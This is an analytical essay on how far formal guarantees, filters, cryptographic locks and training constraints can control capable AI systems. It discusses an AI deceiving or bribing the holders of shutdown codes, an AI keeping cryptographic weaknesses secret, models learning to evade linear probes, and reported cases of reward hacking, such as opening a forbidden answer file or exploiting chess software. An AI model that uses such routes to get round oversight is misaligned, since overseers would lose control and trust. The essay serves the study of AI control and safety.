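Suppose a formal system contained a proof that printing some string x takes a program of more than 1,000,000 bits. A program could list the system's proofs until it reached the first proof of this kind, then print the x in it. That program would need to contain only a description of the system, say 10,000 bits, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 more. So a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million.

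Hasan's proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that a formal system can't prove K(x) > n for large n, so it can't prove both P(x) and K(x) > n either. Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove P(x) without proving anything about K(x).

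The water tank is a counterexample. Its rule is 1.35 ≤ r + u ≤ 4.05, where r is the gauge reading and u is the pump setting. If r and u are each written with a million random digits, the pair x has a complexity of several million bits. One addition and two comparisons still prove that the setting complies, and the same method works for every compliant pair. A fixed share of all pairs complies, so the example also meets Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful.

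Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each action instead of relying on a universal verifier. But such a proof also has to belong to some formal system, so if the conclusion were right, many compliant actions would have no proof to attach.

### The claim that useful networks must be unsafe

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, makes the broader claim that perfect alignment of neural networks is mathematically impossible. The argument concerns universal approximators, which are families of networks that can come as close as desired to any continuous function, given enough neurons. Yao argues that almost every smooth function is full of catastrophic points, that universal approximators can imitate such functions, and that useful tasks require them to.

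Yao's definitions don't support that conclusion. Yao never formally defines a safe input or a catastrophe. For ReLU networks, the paper treats every boundary where a ReLU switches on or off as catastrophic, but the output's slope changes at such a boundary without the output jumping. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a boundary at x = 0, where y is 0.

The calculation fails even if every boundary counts as a catastrophe. For a network of size C with d inputs, Yao puts the share of catastrophic inputs, for a perturbation of size δ, at no less than

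1 − exp(−αC/δᵈ⁻¹)

With two inputs, α is about 0.347. For a single neuron and δ = 0.001, the formula gives a share of almost 100%. But the neuron's boundary is a straight line, and the points within 0.001 of a line cover at most 0.13% of a disc of radius 1. The formula's share also grows as δ shrinks, when it should fall because a narrower strip covers less of the disc. Yao uses the formula to calculate that a network with 99% safe inputs can have a size of at most 0.000028, so even a single neuron would be tens of thousands of times too large.

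The argument about smooth functions misreads a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney. He showed that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has folds along curves and cusps at isolated points. Curves and points have no area, so they don't make almost every input catastrophic.

The flexibility of a whole family of networks also doesn't show how any one of them behaves. Proofs about actual networks, such as Kaulen's robustness proofs for thousands of test images, contradict Yao's conclusion. Nobody disputes that attackers can fool most ordinarily trained classifiers with tiny changes to an image, but this describes how people train networks today and doesn't show that safer training is impossible.

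### Filters outside the model

A more careful result concerns filters, programs that screen a model's prompts or answers without access to its inner workings. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that if certain cryptography is secure, there are language models for which no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. This is their main theorem. Another theorem, about screening answers, also covers filters that use more computation than the model.

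These theorems prove that such models exist, which refutes any claim that one kind of external filter works for every model. They don't prove that a particular filter fails on a particular model. Ball and colleagues admit that their models may behave in contrived ways, but warn that weaknesses once seen as artificial have later caused real damage. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million.

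Because of their assumptions, the theorems don't rule out strict filters. The theorem about prompts requires the filter to accept almost all innocent prompts, so it doesn't cover a filter that allows only a short list of approved requests. The theorem about answers applies where harm is hard to judge, which isn't the case for a pump setting, because the filter can calculate whether the setting is harmful.

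Ball and colleagues conclude that people can't separate an AI system's intelligence from its judgment. Their argument is most persuasive for open-ended assistants from untrusted suppliers, because people want a filter on these assistants to accept nearly any harmless request. Even then, the proof would no longer apply if someone found a fast way to break the cryptography it relies on.

### Locks that rely on hard problems

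Cryptography could also help contain an AI. Encryption could keep the system from reading its overseers' messages, and chips could run only programs with a valid signature. Tegmark and Omohundro base their plan on the premise that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible, but nobody has proved that forging a signature is impossible.

The manufacturer signs programs with a private key, and the chip checks the signatures with the matching public key. The public key determines which signatures are valid, so an AI that reads it has all the information it needs to forge one, and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

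The most basic hardness assumption is that P ≠ NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A computer can check a signature in polynomial time, so if P = NP, it can also forge one in polynomial time, although the polynomial might be too large for forgery to be practical. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that signatures are secure, because it would only show that NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case. A secure signature scheme needs one particular problem to be hard for almost every key, at the key length in use.

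People believe such assumptions in large part because able people have tried and failed to refute them. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives this reason for believing several conjectures and adds that it is "not mathematical evidence". Like a clean record in safety testing, these failures are evidence about future attackers only if those attackers resemble the earlier ones, and AI systems that do mathematics are a distribution shift.

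### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a long-standing conjecture, was disproved in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It stated that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. A stronger version, SETH, concerned formulas with longer clauses. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions such as SETH, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

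OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that refutes both. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is at most 2 to a power proportional to

n × (log log n)/√(log n)

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for every c > 0 the exponent eventually falls below cn. A Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Anthropic released its own proof, and the researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler ones.

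The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 for n = 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the version of the algorithm that achieves the main bound tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Network verifiers therefore gain nothing from it. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard method in practical SAT solvers. The effect on theory is greater, because researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard, including finding k people in a large network who all know one another. Those arguments have lost their premise, although their conclusions may still be true. The same goes for any argument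 from ETH that verifying ReLU networks takes exponential time in the worst case.

P versus NP remains open, and the new algorithm does not come close to settling it. People can translate any NP problem into 3-SAT, but the translation may add so many variables that the gain disappears. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, the best known algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

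### Weaknesses in cryptography that people use

Widely used cryptography does not depend on ETH, but AI has found problems in it too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They had told the US government and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

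According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Any lock that relied on the affected mathematics was therefore weaker from the start than its designers believed, and years without a known attack don't show that it was sound.

Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. gHale (2026) reports in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the agency referred to discoveries by AI companies that affect systems now in use. Otto (2026) adds in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned their own move for several years from now, now plan it for the first half of 2027.

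The December findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which use different mathematics. But those standards also assume that certain problems are hard to solve, and in November Anthropic shared separate results about some of these assumptions. ML-KEM, for encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, depend on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in time that grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial.

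The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) examined the algorithm and concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using it against the NIST standards would currently take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. The algorithm still matters because enlarging the schemes would add less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also explains that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

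Newer cryptographic schemes can fail before they are widely used. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Claude also helped find a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

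### Locks for an AI that can do mathematics

CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems in which operators can replace a scheme quickly. For example, a chip could require two signatures from unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. This is good advice for banks and governments, but replacing a broken scheme helps only if the defenders learn of the weakness in time. Anthropic and OpenAI looked for weaknesses and reported them, whereas an AI that wanted to get past these protections would have a reason to keep its discovery secret.

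Progress in AI mathematics therefore strengthens some parts of a control scheme and weakens others. It makes proofs about software easier to produce, and a correct proof stays correct however capable AI becomes. But it also shortens the time that hardness assumptions can be expected to hold, and nobody can estimate by how much from the decades in which only people attacked them.

Some locks are secure even without the assumption that a computational problem is hard to solve. Suppose a shutdown device can be overridden only with a random 128-bit code, which the overseers keep on paper. An AI that has never had any information about the code can only guess, however intelligent it is. If it made ten billion guesses a second for a century, its chance of success would be about one in 10¹⁹. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved a similar result for encryption with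 a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

Such a lock depends on the code being random, nothing in the device revealing it, and people changing it after each use. Engineers can inspect the device, but they can't check an unproved conjecture that way. The AI could still get the code by deceiving or bribing whoever holds the paper.

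## How optimisation finds routes a constraint leaves open

If an AI bribes the person who keeps the override code on paper, the lock still works exactly as its designers proved. It just no longer controls anything. A constraint controls a system only if it meets a further condition: among the outcomes the system can reach, none that satisfies the constraint may be harmful. If R is the set of outcomes the system can reach, C the set that satisfy the constraint and H the set of harmful ones, the condition is

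R ∩ C ∩ H = ∅

A guarantee usually establishes only that the outcome lies in C, not that it is harmless, and R grows as systems become more capable.

Optimisation makes even small gaps in a constraint matter. Suppose one in a million of the outcomes it permits is harmful. A system that chose at random would almost never reach that outcome, but a system that searches for the highest reward will choose it every time if it has the highest reward.

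### Two routes to the same harm

Suppose a system splits one unit of effort between two activities, in amounts a₁ and a₂, so that a₁ + a₂ = 1. Its reward is a₁ + 0.9a₂. Each activity does one unit of harm per unit of effort, so the total harm is a₁ + a₂. With no other constraint, the system maximises its reward by putting all its effort into the first activity, which gives a reward of 1 and a harm of 1.

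The developers notice the harm and forbid a₁. The system then puts all its effort into a₂. Its reward falls to 0.9 and the harm is still 1, although anyone who tracked only a₁ would report that the ban had fully succeeded. Replacing the ban with a penalty of p per unit of a₁ would not reduce the harm either, because a penalty below 0.1 changes nothing and one above 0.1 moves all the effort to a₂.

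Now add a harmless activity, a₃, that earns 0.95 per unit. Forbidding a₁ then removes all the harm, because a₃ is the best route left. If a₃ earns only 0.85, forbidding a₁ removes none of the harm. The effect of a constraint therefore depends on the next-best route, which isn't part of the constraint. Tests can also mislead, because if a₃ earns 0.85 and the system hasn't yet discovered a₂, the ban works until it does.

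The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in British monetary policy. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Similarly, a₁ measured the harm exactly while the system was unconstrained, but it stopped measuring anything useful once the developers pushed it down.

### Training against a measurement

Developers who want to stop a behaviour in a model can fit a linear probe to detect it and add the probe's reading to the loss. Training then lowers the reading, either by removing the behaviour or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects it.

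Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, worked out how the second can happen. In their simplest model, a network computes activations Wx from an input x, a fixed projection P removes one direction from them, and the network's prediction is a weighted sum, with weights w, of what is left. The input includes an unwanted feature u that helps with the prediction. The column of W that represents u, written W_u, changes during training at the rate

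dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E[δu]

where δ is the prediction error and E[δu] is the average of δ × u. As long as using u would improve the predictions, that average isn't zero, so W_u keeps changing. The change lies along Pw, which contains nothing of the removed direction. If there are two activations and the projection removes the first, for example, u reappears in the second.

Developers can keep finding the new direction and removing it. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small network with ReLUs. When they updated the projection at least every ten steps, a linear probe found almost no trace of the feature, but a nonlinear probe recovered it almost perfectly. The network reached 80% accuracy on a task where no network could exceed 65% without using the feature. It had stored roughly the product of the unwanted feature and another one, much like the product of two coordinates that LEACE can't erase.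 This was a single training run, but something similar happened when they applied LEACE inside an image model during training. At that layer, linear probes could no longer identify the background of a picture, but a nonlinear probe still could. Two layers later, linear probes could identify it again. These results support the LEACE paper's warning that a network might learn to get around its erasers.

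Larger experiments gave more encouraging results. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, on a number puzzle whose answer was in a file that the prompt told it not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When they subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, and it solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. It probably helped that the model could learn to earn the same reward without the file, because the answer was always the lowest number in a range that the prompt supplied.

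The original probe's accuracy depended on how training used the probe. When training could lower the score by changing the activations directly, accuracy fell from 98% to 57% (guessing would give 50%). When the score only affected which attempts earned a reward, accuracy stayed at 87–90%. A newly fitted probe reached 97–98% in both cases.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found a similar difference in Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a toxic answer higher than a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. When they used probes only to choose which of several answers training should favour, toxic answers fell from 23% to about 15%, and AUROC was still at least 0.977. A direct penalty on the probe's reading lowered AUROC to between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with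 0.974 without the penalty. Each result comes from one run, so the difference is only suggestive.

Using the probe to choose outputs leaves a different route open, because a model can score as harmless without being helpful. Fel and colleagues trained two models this way to avoid harmful answers, and the rate of harm fell almost to zero. But the models also refused 14–20% of safe requests, and after longer training they produced moralising passages or repeated refusals.

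*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) trained networks to hide demographic information from an adversary, a second network that tried to recover it. The paper concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that a separately trained attacker must check the result. This advice still holds, but training a new attacker requires new labelled examples. People can easily label whether a model opened a file, but labelling whether it meant to deceive someone is much harder.

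### Compensation inside a trained network

Training may leave several routes in place, although nothing inside the network searches for new ones once training ends. Researchers study this by removing a component, or replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text, and measuring how much the network's output changes. The change is often smaller than the component's own contribution, an effect they call self-repair.

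*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) disabled layers of a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. Disabling an attention layer in the middle of the network lowered the score of the model's preferred next word, but changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) then found this self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

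Some of the compensation for a removed component is arithmetic. A language model divides its final activation vector by a number proportional to the vector's length, and removing a component usually shortens the vector. Suppose a word's score is 15, of which the removed component contributed 0.5, and the length falls from 10 to 9.8. The remaining 14.5 is multiplied by 10/9.8, giving 14.8, so the score drops by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect offsets around 30% of a component's contribution on average.

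Another part of self-repair may also involve no reaction to the damage. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later component always subtracts 70% of what the first added, leaving a net gain of 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the network seems to have repaired 70% of the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally works like this. They weakened a signal in graded steps while four models judged statements true or false. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switched on only after a loss would show no response at first and then a rise. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal even in the intact model. The evidence comes mainly from this one task.

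Whichever explanation is right, removing the component that seems responsible for a behaviour may suppress it much less than expected. Testing components one at a time may also fail to reveal the others that can produce it. GPT-2 Small has eight known backup components for one task. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ranking components by the effect of removing each one from the intact model barely distinguishes the backups from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much more each one matters once the three main components are removed raises the AUROC to 0.94.

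Larger models don't necessarily compensate more for removed components. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They removed components that together contributed 0.5 to Mary's lead over John in the model's scores. In a model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, slightly more than the loss. In a model with 12 billion, it restored only about 0.12.

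The text a model writes can also counteract a change to its activations. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models practical questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a better answer while the steering was still on. Four smaller models did this in under 1% of answers. The recovery was only partial, and one corrected explanation of probability still included a law of optics.

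Telling the model to get back on track if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself even more often, which suggests that the model starts again largely in response to the text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues note that this tendency could protect a model against hostile steering or interfere with steering meant to make it safer.

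### Agents in a wider world

An agent has more routes around a constraint than a network that only returns an answer. Suppose a company rewards a scheduling agent for fast deliveries and forbids any plan that requires drivers to break the speed limit. The agent can still save time by cutting the drivers' breaks. If the company forbids that too, the agent can overload the vans. Even if a gate with a perfect world model checks every plan against these rules without error, the roads may still become more dangerous.

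*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes two real cases. An agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of finishing the race. In a 2025 experiment, researchers told language models to beat a chess program, and models that judged their opponent too strong often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. Maier and colleagues also expect strong optimisation to favour agents that evade human oversight, because oversight prevents some of the actions that would earn a high score.

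### The case for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They reason that training never fully achieves its objective, and that the objective never fully captures what people want. Strong optimisation can turn either gap into serious harm, and nobody can predict when.

In a small example of what can go wrong, developers make n candidate systems and keep the one with the highest test score. The candidates' true values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first case, the score equals the true value, except that one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test and scores 10 despite having a true value of −5. In the second case, no candidate exploits a flaw, but every score includes an independent random error that is typically as large as the differences in true value.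 The table shows the average true value of the chosen system.

| Candidates, n | Rare flaw | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | −5.0 | 2.7 |

With 100 candidates, the two cases give the same average result. Searching further is harmful in the first case and useful in the second.

The mathematical results that Maier and colleagues cite concern the same distinction. They depend mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the error or in the true value. If they are more common in the true value, optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation can become useless or harmful.

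These results don't establish that general-purpose AI is in the harmful case. They cover only particular families of distributions, and they treat stronger optimisation as keeping a smaller top share of the possible trained models, which may not describe what longer training does. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default", because human preferences involve many things that a training objective leaves out. This is a good reason for suspicion, but not knowing how the errors are distributed isn't evidence for the harmful case. The first step also proves less than it seems to, because a system that slightly misses its training objective may still do nearly what people want.

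The further step to loss of control depends on the assumption that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Maier and colleagues state this assumption and note that some philosophers dispute it.

Even if every premise is true, limiting optimisation may not prevent harm. Nobody can be sure a limit is low enough without knowing where optimisation becomes harmful. A limit also helps only when harmful outcomes take more searching to find than useful ones. Stopping at 100 candidates works well in the rare-flaw case, but in the example with two routes, a half-trained system that divides its effort equally between a₁ and a₂ does as much harm as a fully trained one.

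The argument therefore supports caution but doesn't prove that a limit is necessary or sufficient. Its strongest point is that some mistakes can't be reversed. Developers can often find the turning point by going slightly past it and checking the results against independent human judgement, but this doesn't work if the first bad result is a catastrophe.

### Constraints that leave fewer routes

Engineers can reply that the developers in the two-route example chose a poor constraint. If they had limited the total effort, a₁ + a₂, to 0.5, the harm could not have exceeded 0.5 whichever route the system took. More generally, if a unit of some resource can do at most k units of harm by any route, limiting the system to B units limits the harm to kB, and nobody has to list the routes. For example, the water tank's pump raises the level by at most 0.5 metres an hour, so water a metre below the upper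 limit will take at least two hours to reach it, even if an attacker controls the pump.

The bound requires a known k and a system that can't obtain more of the resource. Both conditions are realistic for pumps, motors and sealed supplies of chemicals. They are less realistic for text. A single sentence can give away a password or start a panic, so a limit on the number of words guarantees very little. An agent with a bank account may also be able to buy more computing power than its developers gave it.

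Constraints on whole classes of action work similarly. A computer with no network connection can't reach any website, but one with a list of forbidden sites can still reach any site that nobody thought to list. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones for the same reason. Restricting a system's capabilities goes further still, as with a program that can only book flights. Maier and colleagues likewise suggest smaller models as one way to limit optimisation.

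These constraints reduce performance more. Limiting total effort to 0.5 halves the reward as well as the harm, and an assistant without a network connection can't look anything up. Forbidding a₁ reduces the reward by only a tenth, so developers under commercial pressure may prefer it, even though it achieves nothing. A small loss of reward shows only that the system has found a substitute that earns almost as much, which may be a₂ or a harmless activity like a₃. To judge the constraint, developers have to look at what the system now does instead.
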